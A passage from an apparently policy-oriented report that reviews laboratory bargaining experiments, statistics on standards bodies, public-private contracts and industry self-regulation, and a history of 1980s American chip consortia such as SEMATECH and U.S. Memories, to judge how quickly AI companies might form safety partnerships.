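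The talks lasted roughly ten minutes, and a large share of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, many in the last few seconds. Across the experiments, changing the prizes or the players' information about them could change who got what, but it had much less effect on when they settled.

This suggests that a deadline largely determines when negotiators agree. If a government gives companies a year to agree on a common safety test before it chooses one itself, as section 2 suggested it might, they will probably agree near the end of the year. A six-month deadline might save six months. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which combined the results of earlier studies, found that high time pressure made negotiators concede more and made agreement more likely. But time pressure affected negotiators' behavior more in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and talks over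 an AI safety partnership would be complex. A very short deadline can also backfire, because sides that start far apart may run out of time before they can settle.

Most talks about AI safety partnerships have no deadline at which the companies lose anything, which suggests that they will drag on. Roth and colleagues did not test this, because all their bargainers had a time limit. Talks without a time limit are closer to the war of attrition, a model in which the only pressure to settle comes from the steady losses caused by delay.

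A theoretical paper, *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, gives some reason to think that negotiations without a fixed end date are not always slower. In its model, people wait for a firm deadline because each side is too optimistic about its own bargaining power. This delay disappears if the deadline could arrive at any moment and the sides can make offers often enough. An accident or a sudden new law could serve as such a deadline for AI companies, but only if they think one is likely and expect to be worse off without an agreement when it comes.

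The penalty for missing a deadline matters as much as the date. Bargainers in the laboratory got nothing if they missed the deadline, while AI companies that miss a target for founding a joint body usually carry on as before. They can also announce a new target, and if everyone expects them to, the original date puts little pressure on anyone.

### From joint research to higher prices

Competition regulators worry that rivals who work together on research will also stop competing on price. Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, tested this with 114 students at Tilburg University, who played as 57 pairs of rival sellers without knowing who their rival was. Each seller set a price in each of 35 rounds and decided every five rounds how much to spend on research that lowered its production costs. One seller's research either did nothing for the other (no spillover)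 or lowered the other's costs just as much (full spillover).

In 31 of the pairs, the sellers could sign a binding contract to do the same amount of research, while in the other 26 they could not. Nobody could sign a contract on prices or send messages about them.

Suetens measured price collusion on a scale where 0 is the price that competing sellers would charge and 1 is the price that would maximise their combined profit. The averages were:

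| Situation | No spillover | Full spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Research contracts not available | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Contracts available, but none in force | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Research contract in force | 0.49 | 0.41 |

When a research contract was in force, prices moved almost halfway from competition to full collusion, although the contract did not cover prices. The sellers had a strong incentive to coordinate prices too, because setting prices together raises profits by 29% to 39% in the model behind the game, compared with 3% to 9% for planning research together.

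Joint research can still benefit the public if prices stay competitive. In the model with full spillover, it raises the total gain to buyers and sellers by about 7%. If the sellers also colluded fully on price, the total would be about 12% lower than with separate research and full competition. At the 0.41 level of collusion in the table, the formulas give almost the same total as with no joint research. The case for joint research in section 2 depends heavily on the spillover model's assumption that companies keep competing for customers.

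The evidence that contracts caused the higher prices is good but not perfect. Suetens decided which pairs could sign a contract, but the players decided whether to sign, and cooperative people may be more likely both to sign contracts and to keep prices high. She addressed part of this problem by looking at 20 pairs that had a contract in some rounds but not others, and found that they colluded more while they had one. Fixed differences between pairs can't explain that result, but a pair that was getting along better at some point might have started both signing contracts and colluding more.

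Suetens regards her result as a minimum, because managers of real companies can meet and talk. But managers, unlike her students, can be fined for colluding. She also notes that regulators often know which companies do joint research, so they know which ones to check for collusion.

The experiment is less informative about AI safety work. Like the spillover model, it dealt with research that lowers production costs, and each market had only two sellers, which makes collusion easiest. A shared test for dangerous abilities gives companies little direct reason to raise prices. Regulators have stronger grounds to suspect collusion when a joint body includes the people who decide on products and prices, so companies could reduce the risk by sending safety researchers instead.

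### What the laboratory can and cannot show

The main strength of these experiments is that researchers can change one condition and keep the others the same. If pairs and large groups play under the same payoff rule and get different results, the difference cannot come from one side having better lawyers or a more valuable product. Researchers who study real partnerships can rarely do this, because the companies that join usually differ from those that don't.

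But the players were mostly students playing for small sums. The Amsterdam players earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours, and the Tilburg players between €11.50 and €30.50. Each player decided alone, while a company's decision may have to pass through lawyers, a board and investors, any of whom can delay it. The students in Suetens's experiment had a calculator that showed the profit from any combination of choices. No AI company has anything similar for a safety partnership, and companies that disagree about what a partnership is worth have another reason to wait.

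The price result has a good chance of carrying over to companies, because they pursue profit anyway. The refusals in Amsterdam are harder to judge. A student could turn down a few cents because someone else was getting more, but a chief executive who turned down $5 million for that reason would have to explain it to the board. The board might still agree if the rival could use its larger gain to take customers, a danger the students did not face.

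## Statistics on how long agreements take and who joins

Researchers have also compiled statistics on real agreements, sometimes hundreds of them. These studies lack the controls of a laboratory experiment, but they cover organisations with large sums at stake. AI safety partnerships are still too few for this kind of analysis, so the nearest evidence comes from internet standards, public building contracts, research alliances and the chemical industry.

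### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft to its committees, but a draft becomes a standard only with "rough consensus", which in practice means support from well over half of the active participants. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) follows 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. The 1,053 that became standards took an average of 774 days, a little over two years.

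As the internet became commercial, the share of IETF participants who worked in the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. To see whether this shift slowed the committees down, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. Those documents go through the same review as standards, but nobody has to follow them, so companies have little reason to block them.

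| Year of first draft | Average days to publish a standard | Average days to publish other documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 490 | 221 |
| 1995 | 738 | 426 |
| 1997 | 673 | 558 |
| 1998 | 488 | 652 |
| 1999 | 814 | 652 |
| 2001 | 1,002 | 692 |
| 2003 | 703 | 514 |

(The 2003 averages are probably too low, because 27 drafts from that year were still unfinished when the data ended in 2008.)

Both kinds of document took longer to complete, but the increase was larger for standards. The gap between them widened by 7.8 days for each extra percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee. Participation rose by 30 points, so Simcoe estimates that commercial interests added about eight months to a typical standard, with an error range of about four to eleven months.

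About half of that estimate depends on Simcoe's assumption that, without disputes, standards would have come out slightly faster in more commercial committees, as the comparison documents did. For standards alone, each percentage point was associated with a delay of only 4.2 days, or about four months in total. Authors may also have turned some disputed standards into informational documents, which would make the comparison less reliable. Simcoe tried to correct for this by inferring authors' original intentions from the wording of first drafts, and got a larger but much less precise estimate.

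This is good evidence for the war of attrition model in section 2, which predicts longer delays when the winner gains much more than the loser. The effect was also strongest for standards closest to new products, and weak or absent for some of the basic ones. If the same holds for AI companies, they will probably agree on a common format for reporting accidents sooner than on a method that makes their models more useful to customers.

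But conflict explains only part of the time a standard takes. Hardly anyone had a reason to fight over the comparison documents, yet they still took 595 days, about three-quarters as long as a standard. People spent that time writing, commenting, revising and waiting for reviewers. Standards may also be harder to write, and if so, conflict explains even less of the time.

Standards with an author from a university or non-profit took about five months longer than others, after the same comparison with informational documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since a professor who cares about a single standard can't give way in one committee and ask for a favour in another, as a company can. When he compares drafts within the same committee, the difference shrinks to three months and could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it matters for AI safety, where many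 proposals come from universities and non-profits.

Two years is also only part of the time a partnership takes to form. Simcoe's measurement starts when someone submits a written draft to the IETF, which opened in 1986 and already had members, rules and a way of settling disputes. A new AI partnership would first have to agree on how to make decisions. *Sharing Standards* (Rada, 2000) also describes the IETF as much faster than the International Organization for Standardization.

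### Private finance contracts

Britain launched the Private Finance Initiative (PFI) in 1992. In a PFI deal, companies raise the money for a public building such as a hospital or school, build it, and provide services in it under a long contract. The National Audit Office's *Improving the PFI tendering process* (2007) examined 49 of these deals that closed in England between April 2004 and June 2006. They took an average of 34 months from inviting bids to closing the deal, with schools averaging 25 months, hospitals 38 and other projects 47. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sixty-Third Report* gives a range of 16 to 73 months for the same deals.

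Practice didn't make the process much faster. By 2007 public authorities had signed more than 750 PFI deals, and the government had issued standard contracts to shorten negotiations, yet deals that closed between 2000 and 2003 took an average of 33 months. A witness quoted in the Public Accounts Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* said that a new, centrally run schools programme was averaging 22 months, only three months less than earlier schools.

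Almost half of the time came after the authority had ended the competition by picking a preferred bidder. Talks with that bidder lasted more than a year on average and up to five years in some cases. In a third of the projects, the two sides made major changes to the deal during these talks. The National Audit Office thought authorities could have avoided much of the delay by settling the design and the budget earlier. It found well-run projects that took 18 months in all. A government that wants to test an AI company's unreleased model has no competing bidders at any stage, because only that company can supply the model.

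Negotiating was also expensive. Authorities spent an average of just over £3 million per deal on outside advisers, and those that had set a budget for advice overspent it by 75% on average. In *Costs in Public-Private Partnerships*, Dudkin and Välilä (2005) estimated that bidding and negotiation in such projects, mostly British ones, cost all parties together more than a tenth of a project's capital value on average. The £3 million spent on advisers was then worth about $5.5 million, more than half of CAISI's annual budget today, so a small safety body could not afford to spend as much on negotiating a deal as a hospital did.

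Infrastructure contracts are an imperfect comparison. In a PFI deal, one public buyer pays one group of companies for something it can describe, such as a school with a certain number of classrooms, and the companies expect to profit. In a safety partnership, several rivals may have to pay for a shared result and reveal secrets to each other or to a government, and they may not know at the start what the work will involve. These differences probably make safety partnerships slower to agree on. But a PFI contract has to satisfy lenders and divide up risks for decades, while a testing agreement can be a few pages long and end whenever one side wants. The 34 months are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI, but they show that governments can take almost three years to close a deal even when both sides want it and have hundreds of earlier deals to copy.

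Averages also hide differences between projects. In 1996 a British transport minister told Parliament that road projects took 13 months from invitation to award, but he declined to give a figure for other transport projects because their differences in scale and complexity would make an average "meaningless" (Hansard, 1996).

### Who works with whom

A 1984 American law reduces the antitrust risk for companies that register their joint research with the government. The registrations give economists a public list of research joint ventures (RJVs) and their members. Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007) used this list to study which companies team up, and found that companies of similar size were more likely to do so (*Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVs*). Their explanation is that a large company has less to gain from making a small rival more efficient. This agrees with the point in section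 2 that a leader has the least reason to share, and suggests that the biggest AI companies will find it easier to partner with each other than with smaller developers.

Registration is voluntary, so the list leaves out companies that saw no legal risk or preferred to keep quiet. It is useful for finding out who joins a partnership, but not how long one takes to form, because it doesn't record how long the members talked before signing.

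*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) studied many research consortia sponsored by Japan's government, comparing members' patents in the relevant technologies before, during and after they took part. Consortia did better when they worked on basic research and when their members had more to learn from each other's research. They did somewhat worse when their members competed more closely for customers, although the evidence for this was weaker.

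These results fit the spillover model in section 2 and support starting with pre-competitive work. But the government helped choose the projects, and it may have picked promising ones. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, since the most useful result may be a test that everyone can use for free.

Direct rivals can also reduce the risk of working together by limiting what they work on. In *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, Oxley and Sampson (2004) studied research alliances among electronics and telecommunications companies. Partners that competed directly were more likely to limit an alliance to research than to include manufacturing or marketing as well. Oxley and Sampson argue that even a jointly owned company, which lets each partner watch the other, may not protect the partners' secrets well enough for them to share freely.

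Something similar could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models already on the market in 2025. AI companies may also sign some agreements quickly because those agreements leave out the work that would require them to share anything valuable. The main weakness of the evidence is that Oxley and Sampson could see only the alliances that companies formed. Some pairs of rivals presumably found even a narrow alliance too risky, so the effect of rivalry on cooperation is probably larger than its effect on scope alone.

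### Conditions of success

The most cited review of partnerships led by governments is Ansell and Gash's *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008). It covers 137 cases in which a public agency brought companies, citizens' groups or other outsiders into a formal process for making decisions by consensus. They concluded that success depends on:

- whether the parties have a history of conflict or cooperation
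- what they stand to gain by taking part
- how unequal they are in power and resources
- who leads the process
- what rules it follows

Within the process, they stressed face-to-face talks, trust, commitment and a shared understanding of the problem. Small early successes can build trust and make the parties willing to try something harder. Askell and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI companies.

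Ansell and Gash argue that parties have less reason to keep negotiating if they can get what they want elsewhere, such as from a court or a legislature. An AI company that expects to win over lawmakers may therefore attend meetings for years without conceding anything. Ansell and Gash also warn that building trust takes time, and that an agency that cannot wait should not choose a collaborative approach.

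The review is better at suggesting what could go wrong than at predicting which partnerships will succeed. Ansell and Gash found their cases by searching the published literature. Most were studies of a single American partnership, and many concerned local disputes over natural resources such as water and forests. Those studies defined success differently. Ansell and Gash drew their list of factors from the same cases they used to support it, and did not estimate how much each factor matters. Neighbours in a river dispute also usually have to deal with each other for decades, while an AI company may expect to outpace its rivals within a few years.

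### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

A partnership can form quickly but change little. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In October 1989, after the accident, the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. When researchers first tested the results, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

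King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using data on about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. The companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those that didn't, and they were dirtier, even compared with similar companies. Well-known companies have more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and dirtier ones may want the protection that membership offers if something goes wrong.

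In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry did better after 1990, but the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. When they instead compared each company with its own record over time, the difference between members and non-members could have been due to chance. That comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left. The cautious conclusion is that they found no sign that the programme helped.

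The slow improvement has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. In that case, the programme would have done some good that doesn't show up in a comparison of members and non-members.

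In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 1,523 companies and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. A company usually joins with all of its plants, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade a company to join, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant without directly changing how much that plant pollutes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used such cases to estimate how membership itself affected pollution.

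They found no reduction in plants' pollution per worker. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's average progress. Their method assumes that a company's plants don't learn from each other how to pollute less. If the plants do, the estimates would probably overstate the programme's benefit, so the finding of no benefit would still hold.

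Without these corrections, the programme looks like a success. Between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per worker fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants. The association could have truthfully published those figures. A voluntary AI safety scheme could look successful in the same way if the companies that join would have improved anyway, for example because of pressure from large customers.

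*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) names three general problems with industry self-regulation: bad performers join to hide among good ones, members stop trying once they are in, and outsiders free-ride on the industry's better reputation. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government already distrusts. Because those industries differed from others from the start, comparing industries with and without codes would not settle how serious these problems are.

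Responsible Care had no outside certification until 2002, so neither study tests the programme in its later form, but both are strong evidence against relying on unchecked promises. The studies were possible only because American law required large plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A similar study of AI companies would first need a measure of safety that covers both members and non-members and doesn't depend on the scheme's own reports.

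### The partnerships that never formed

Most of these data cover only signed agreements. The PFI average, for instance, leaves out deals that never closed. The National Audit Office's *Allocation and management of risk in Ministry of Defence PFI projects* reports that the defence deals it surveyed took 37 months on average, but that the ministry had given up on private finance in at least seven other projects. The ministry abandoned one of these, a training scheme for armoured vehicle crews, after spending six years and £15 million on it.

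Suppose researchers propose ten AI safety partnerships in the same month. Five years later, four have led to agreements, which took one, two, two and three years, and the other six are still under discussion. The four agreements took two years on average, but most of the ten proposals still have no agreement after five, so someone who proposes a similar partnership should not expect an agreement within two years.

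Leaving failed partnerships out of the data can also hide the reasons for delay. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible partnerships between direct rivals form, compared with 80 of 100 between companies that don't compete, and that those that form take two years on average in both groups. A database of only the 100 successful partnerships would suggest that rivalry has no effect on how long agreement takes, even though partnerships between rivals failed to form four times as often.

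The IETF is unusual because it keeps a public record of drafts that fail. Its committees received 3,521 drafts between 1993 and 2003, and about half were never published. Failed drafts that had been revised at least once lasted 487 days on average before their authors gave up. When Simcoe added failed and unfinished drafts to his analysis, commercial participation still widened the gap between standards and other documents. But for standards alone, the link between commercial participation and delay became weak enough that it could be due to chance.

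Researchers could build a similar record for AI by listing proposals as people make them and following each one until it leads to an agreement or its supporters give up. A proposal still open after three years would count as having taken at least three years, instead of dropping out of the data. The hardest cases to include would be private talks that companies abandoned before anyone published a proposal.

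## The American chip consortia of the 1980s

In the 1980s, many of the same American chip and computer companies tried several kinds of joint organization in response to the same Japanese competition. Comparing these attempts helps explain what stops partnerships from forming, which is hard to learn from signed agreements. The table lists four of them, roughly in order of how close the joint work came to the products that members sold.

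| Body | Joint work | Founded | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) | Paying for research at universities | 1982 | Still running |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | Long-range computer research in its own laboratories | 1982 | Board voted to dissolve it in 2000 |
| SEMATECH | Better methods and equipment for making chips | 1987 | Became part of a state university in 2015 |
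| U.S. Memories | Making memory chips for sale | Never | Collapsed in January 1990, seven months after its launch |

### The Japanese challenge

American companies led the world in chips until the early 1980s, when Japanese companies with government support began to overtake them. In the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that his colleague Andy Grove spoke of "X curves", because the falling American line on market-share charts crossed the rising Japanese line.

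The Defense Department needed advanced chips for its weapons, and in December 1985 one of its officials asked for a study of the problem. *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, says the study found that Japanese companies led in 12 of 25 chip products and processes, American companies led in five, and they were about level in the other eight.

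In September 1986, before that study came out, the industry's trade association set up a task force to plan SEMATECH. Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, lobbied for it in Washington. He spent so much time there that he nearly let his own company fail, a former SEMATECH chief executive told MIT Technology Review (2011).

A former Commerce Department official told GAO that only national security could justify federal money for such a consortium, and that only the Defense Department had enough to spare. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) called SEMATECH's own purposes "chiefly commercial". The Japanese challenge therefore gave the companies a common interest and the government a reason to pay.

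### SEMATECH's first two years

Fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in August 1987. That December, Congress approved $100 million for the consortium's first year and expected to provide the same amount each year for five years. The companies had to provide at least half of the annual budget of about $200 million. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

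The federal money came with conditions. The Defense Department assigned its research agency, DARPA, to oversee SEMATECH. DARPA did not sign an agreement until May 1988, after SEMATECH had promised a more detailed plan and agreed to spend at least a fifth of its budget on outside projects.

SEMATECH had trouble finding a chief executive. In 1988 the Senate voted to cut its next federal payment to $45 million because the consortium still had no top executives and was falling behind schedule, Physics Today reported. Then Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, agreed to take the job, and congressional leaders privately told him that the full $100 million was almost certain. Congress approved the full amount that October.

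SEMATECH moved quickly once it had money and a site. It chose Austin, Texas, in January 1988, expanded its staff from 40 to 400 during the year, and opened its factory on 15 November. That month more than 200 people from the member companies attended a three-day workshop on how to design and build one, and six companies planned to copy SEMATECH's factory. In March 1989 SEMATECH produced the first chips made entirely at its own site.

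If the task force counts as the first proposal, SEMATECH's three formation dates are:

- first proposal: September 1986
- agreement among the companies: August 1987
- first joint output, the workshop: November 1988

Reaching an agreement took 11 months and producing something took another 15, for a total of 26. The total is 30 months if counted to the first chips. If DARPA's signature counts as the agreement, the 26 months split into 20 to reach an agreement and six to produce something.

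SEMATECH was fast compared with the examples in section 4. It formed, hired 400 people and opened a factory in about the time the Internet Engineering Task Force took to finish an average standard. But the companies already had a trade association that could bring them together, and they were losing sales every year.

The government was slower to set up SEMATECH's advisory council, which nobody urgently needed. A law created the council in December 1987, but almost two years later it had never met because the Defense Department had not put forward the names of its seven industry members. The department worried that the council would duplicate another committee. The council's first annual report still came out, written by a Commerce Department official.

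### The quarrel over what to share

Early in the planning, some people suggested that SEMATECH run a shared factory to supply its members with chips, but the companies dropped the idea. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the think tank CSIS, SEMATECH's charter barred it from making chips for sale. It planned instead to run a complete production line as a demonstration and to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house.

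SEMATECH needed a manufacturing process for its demonstration line, and the best ones belonged to its members. AT&T and IBM each lent it the technology for a different memory chip. But AT&T considered its process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the details with other members, and they would have gained little from further improvements to it. For the next stage, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard to develop test devices with a process that all members could use.

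Some of the chipmakers' secrecy may have been unnecessary. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that when members discussed their manufacturing problems, they often found they had been protecting similar trade secrets. AI companies may also be overestimating how much a rival would learn from their safety methods, though they can't find out without revealing something about those methods.

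SEMATECH changed direction in 1989 after an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. If the American suppliers failed, every member would depend on equipment from Japan, where its main competitors were based. Members could help suppliers without sharing their own manufacturing processes with each other, so SEMATECH began paying equipment makers to improve their machines. By 1991 outside projects took about 48% of its budget, and in 1992 it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

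GAO thought that a study of the suppliers at the start would have led SEMATECH to build a cheaper factory and fund the right projects sooner. SEMATECH formed quickly, but another few months of planning might have saved more time than they took.

### Free-riders and departures

SEMATECH's founders knew that companies might wait to see whether the consortium succeeded before paying for it, so they required latecomers to pay dues for every year they had missed. Each founder also had to commit to four years of full funding and give two years' notice before leaving.

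Back dues remove much of the reason to wait, but they also make joining more expensive every year. By mid-1992 even the smallest company would have owed several million dollars to join, and SEMATECH had no serious applicants, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). The ordinary dues were already a problem for small companies. T. J. Rodgers, head of Cypress Semiconductor, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club" for large chip makers.

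SEMATECH had trouble keeping equipment exclusive to its members. At first, suppliers that took its money had to wait a year before selling the resulting machines to non-members. But suppliers needed customers worldwide to survive, and in 1991 SEMATECH replaced this restriction with a right for members to buy first. Suppliers could then sell to everyone else, including Japanese chip makers, as soon as a machine was ready.

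LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that all three objected to the consortium's new focus on equipment suppliers. LSI Logic and Harris had wanted better manufacturing methods. The change also made membership less valuable, because outsiders could now buy much of what SEMATECH paid for. None of the three gave this as its reason for leaving, but it may have contributed, since they left after the change.

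SEMATECH's budget for its first five years, through the end of 1992, totaled $990 million, roughly half of it public money. DARPA then proposed cutting its yearly payment to $80 million and later making SEMATECH compete with other applicants. Ten of the 12 remaining members told GAO, or implied, that they would not pay more to fill the gap. But two years later SEMATECH announced that it would give up its annual federal grant, and by 1997 it was operating without one. It later turned to the international chip industry, moved to Albany, New York, and went into a long decline. The State University of New York's polytechnic absorbed it in 2015.

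### Research further from the product

The Semiconductor Research Corporation avoided most of these quarrels. Noyce and other industry leaders created it in 1982 to pool the resources of companies and universities. Its members fund university research without having to reveal how they make their chips, and the results are years away from any product. It now has more than 25 companies and government agencies as members and works with more than 100 universities.

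Research that is easy to share may not solve an urgent problem. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) had existed for four years when the industry began to plan SEMATECH, and American chip makers were still losing ground. SEMATECH spent about $10 million a year on long-term research at universities and federal laboratories, only about a twentieth of its budget.

Computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in late 1982, after Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to produce a new kind of computer by 1991. MCC's first head was Bobby Ray Inman, an admiral who had run the National Security Agency. MCC did its own research on subjects such as software, chip packaging and artificial intelligence, and for many years it accepted no government money.

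The consortium's main troubles came after it formed. Members were reluctant to send their good researchers and often failed to use the results. Holding back good researchers is another form of free-riding, because a company can keep them at home and still receive the results. But if every member does this, the results may not be worth using.

SEMATECH did better with borrowed staff. By September 1989 it had 181 people on loan from members, usually for two years, and they took what they learned back to their employers. The number a company could send generally depended on how much it paid, so companies had reason to compete for places. SEMATECH also promised not to hire any of them permanently without the employer's consent. A senior engineer on loan said his company had screened seven applicants for each one it sent for an interview. An AI safety body that borrowed researchers could easily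 copy these rules.

### Why U.S. Memories failed

In 1988 American computer makers could not get enough memory chips, most of which came from Japan. In response, the industry announced a plan in June 1989 to form U.S. Memories, a company that would make chips with technology licensed from IBM and sell them to its owners (Los Angeles Times, *Joint Venture in Memory Chips Proposed by 7 U.S. Companies*, 1989). The plan called for $500 million from investors and about the same amount in loans, but no federal money. The company's president was Sanford Kane, an IBM vice president who had helped to organise SEMATECH.

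Seven companies backed it at the start: Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic and National Semiconductor. Kane then spent seven months looking for more investors and found none.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prospects Fade for U.S. Memories* (1989) lists the companies that declined to invest in U.S. Memories, most of which belong to two groups. One group, Apple, Sun and Unisys, made computers and would have been customers. Investors had to promise to buy some of their chips from U.S. Memories, and buyers had less reason to do so as the chip shortage ended. A one-megabit chip cost about $40 at the peak in 1988, $14 in June 1989 and $6 that December. Sun's chairman said he did not care where his chips came from if he had a steady supply at a reasonable price. Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry* quotes an expert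 on technology policy who called it very risky to depend on a supplier that might be neither the best nor the cheapest.

Micron, Motorola and Texas Instruments also declined to fund U.S. Memories. They were the only American companies still selling memory chips on the open market, so they had little to gain from funding a new competitor, though they may have had other reasons for declining.

Rodgers of Cypress argued that companies should compete individually, and he threatened to sue if the venture ever made products that competed with his.

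Kane cut the amount he wanted from industry investors from $500 million to $150 million and planned one factory instead of several. In return, U.S. Memories would need guaranteed buyers for at least 75% of its output before it could start. In January 1990 he met representatives of 11 companies in a Dallas hotel. The chairman put up a poster listing the companies, with blank columns for how much each would invest and how many chips it would buy. Only IBM and Digital would commit to buying a significant share of their chips from the venture, and the group could not reach $150 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (1990). Weeks earlier, the seven founders alone had reportedly pledged $170 million. Some of those pledges evidently depended on others joining, or were never firm.

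Kane and other supporters blamed falling prices and short-sighted managers. "Maybe we need another crisis," the head of an electronics trade association said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990). But an earlier plan had failed during the chip shortage. In 1988 the venture capitalist Pierre Lamond asked Apple, Sun, Compaq and Digital to guarantee leases for a memory-chip factory. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails* reports that all four were short of chips, but none would sign. The cases differ, since Lamond was proposing a start-up without IBM's technology, but the end of the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

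All seven backers of U.S. Memories belonged to SEMATECH, as did Micron, Motorola and Texas Instruments, so a dislike of cooperation can't explain why U.S. Memories failed either. Antitrust law probably mattered little, since Kane's lawyers expected the government to approve the venture. The main differences were that SEMATECH stayed away from its members' products, cost each of them at most $15 million a year and received half of its money from public funds. MCC formed without federal money, so a subsidy isn't always necessary. The most likely obstacles were therefore the size of the investment and the closeness to members' products, but there are too few cases to tell which mattered more.

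Within ten days of the collapse, Intel announced a memory-chip deal with a Japanese-owned company, and IBM announced one with Siemens of Germany. Intel and IBM both said they would have made the deals anyway. A deal with one foreign partner was apparently easier to arrange than a joint factory with a dozen American companies.

### Did SEMATECH work?

American chip makers stopped losing market share around 1990. Dataquest, a market research firm, found that their share of the world market rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991. GAO could not tell how much of the improvement was due to SEMATECH. The yen had also risen, which made Japanese chips more expensive to produce in dollars. AT&T warned that American companies tended to keep their market share during recessions and lose it afterwards.

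Another research firm, VLSI Research, credited SEMATECH with helping American companies catch up in yield, which is the percentage of chips on a silicon wafer that work. Its figures are as follows:

| Year | American yield | Japanese yield | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| 1987 | 60% | 79% | 19 |
| 1988 | 67% | 81% | 14 |
| 1989 | 74% | 85% | 11 |
| 1990 | 80% | 89% | 9 |
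| 1991 | 84% | 93% | 9 |

Half of the ten-point improvement after 1987 came by 1988, when SEMATECH had hardly begun to share anything. Whatever caused that early progress may have continued, so SEMATECH probably deserves credit for only part of the rest.

Sematech's members disagreed about what they had gained. Of the 13 that answered the General Accounting Office in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even overall. Two others, AT&T and Texas Instruments, had reached that point only in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, and the remaining three gave no overall answer. Intel reportedly believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year.

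Irwin and Klenow examined how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. If it made companies pay for useful research they would otherwise have left to others, their total spending should have risen by up to $100 million a year. If it mainly stopped them from duplicating each other's work, their spending could have fallen.

Joining SEMATECH could let a company spend less on research overall, even if the joint research replaced little of its own. Suppose, for simplicity, that 14 members of equal size each pay in a dollar and the government matches it, giving SEMATECH $28 to spend. If each dollar of joint research replaces only ten cents of a member's own research, the member can cut its own spending by $2.80 and still know as much as before. After paying its dues, it has saved $1.80.

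Irwin and Klenow compared 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. SEMATECH's members together spent about $300 million a year less on research than would be expected from the behaviour of non-members. Irwin and Klenow conclude that the members were avoiding duplicate research. If so, the members had good reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, and the argument for a subsidy was weak.

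The estimate is uncertain. The data covered only six of the 14 members, because others, such as IBM, did not mainly make chips. Companies also chose whether to join, and if non-members had increased their research, it would look as if members had cut theirs. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a chapter in a National Academies review, calls the effect small and only marginally statistically significant. Irwin and Klenow also looked at members' profits, investment and productivity, but those results were much less informative.

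The members' refusal in 1992 to replace $20 million of federal money also seems inconsistent with a saving of $300 million a year. They may have been bargaining, since admitting that they could pay would have made a cut more likely. Their decision to give up the grant two years later supports that reading. But lower spending doesn't prove greater efficiency, since in the spillover model in section 2, companies that plan their research together sometimes do less of it.

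### What carries over to AI safety

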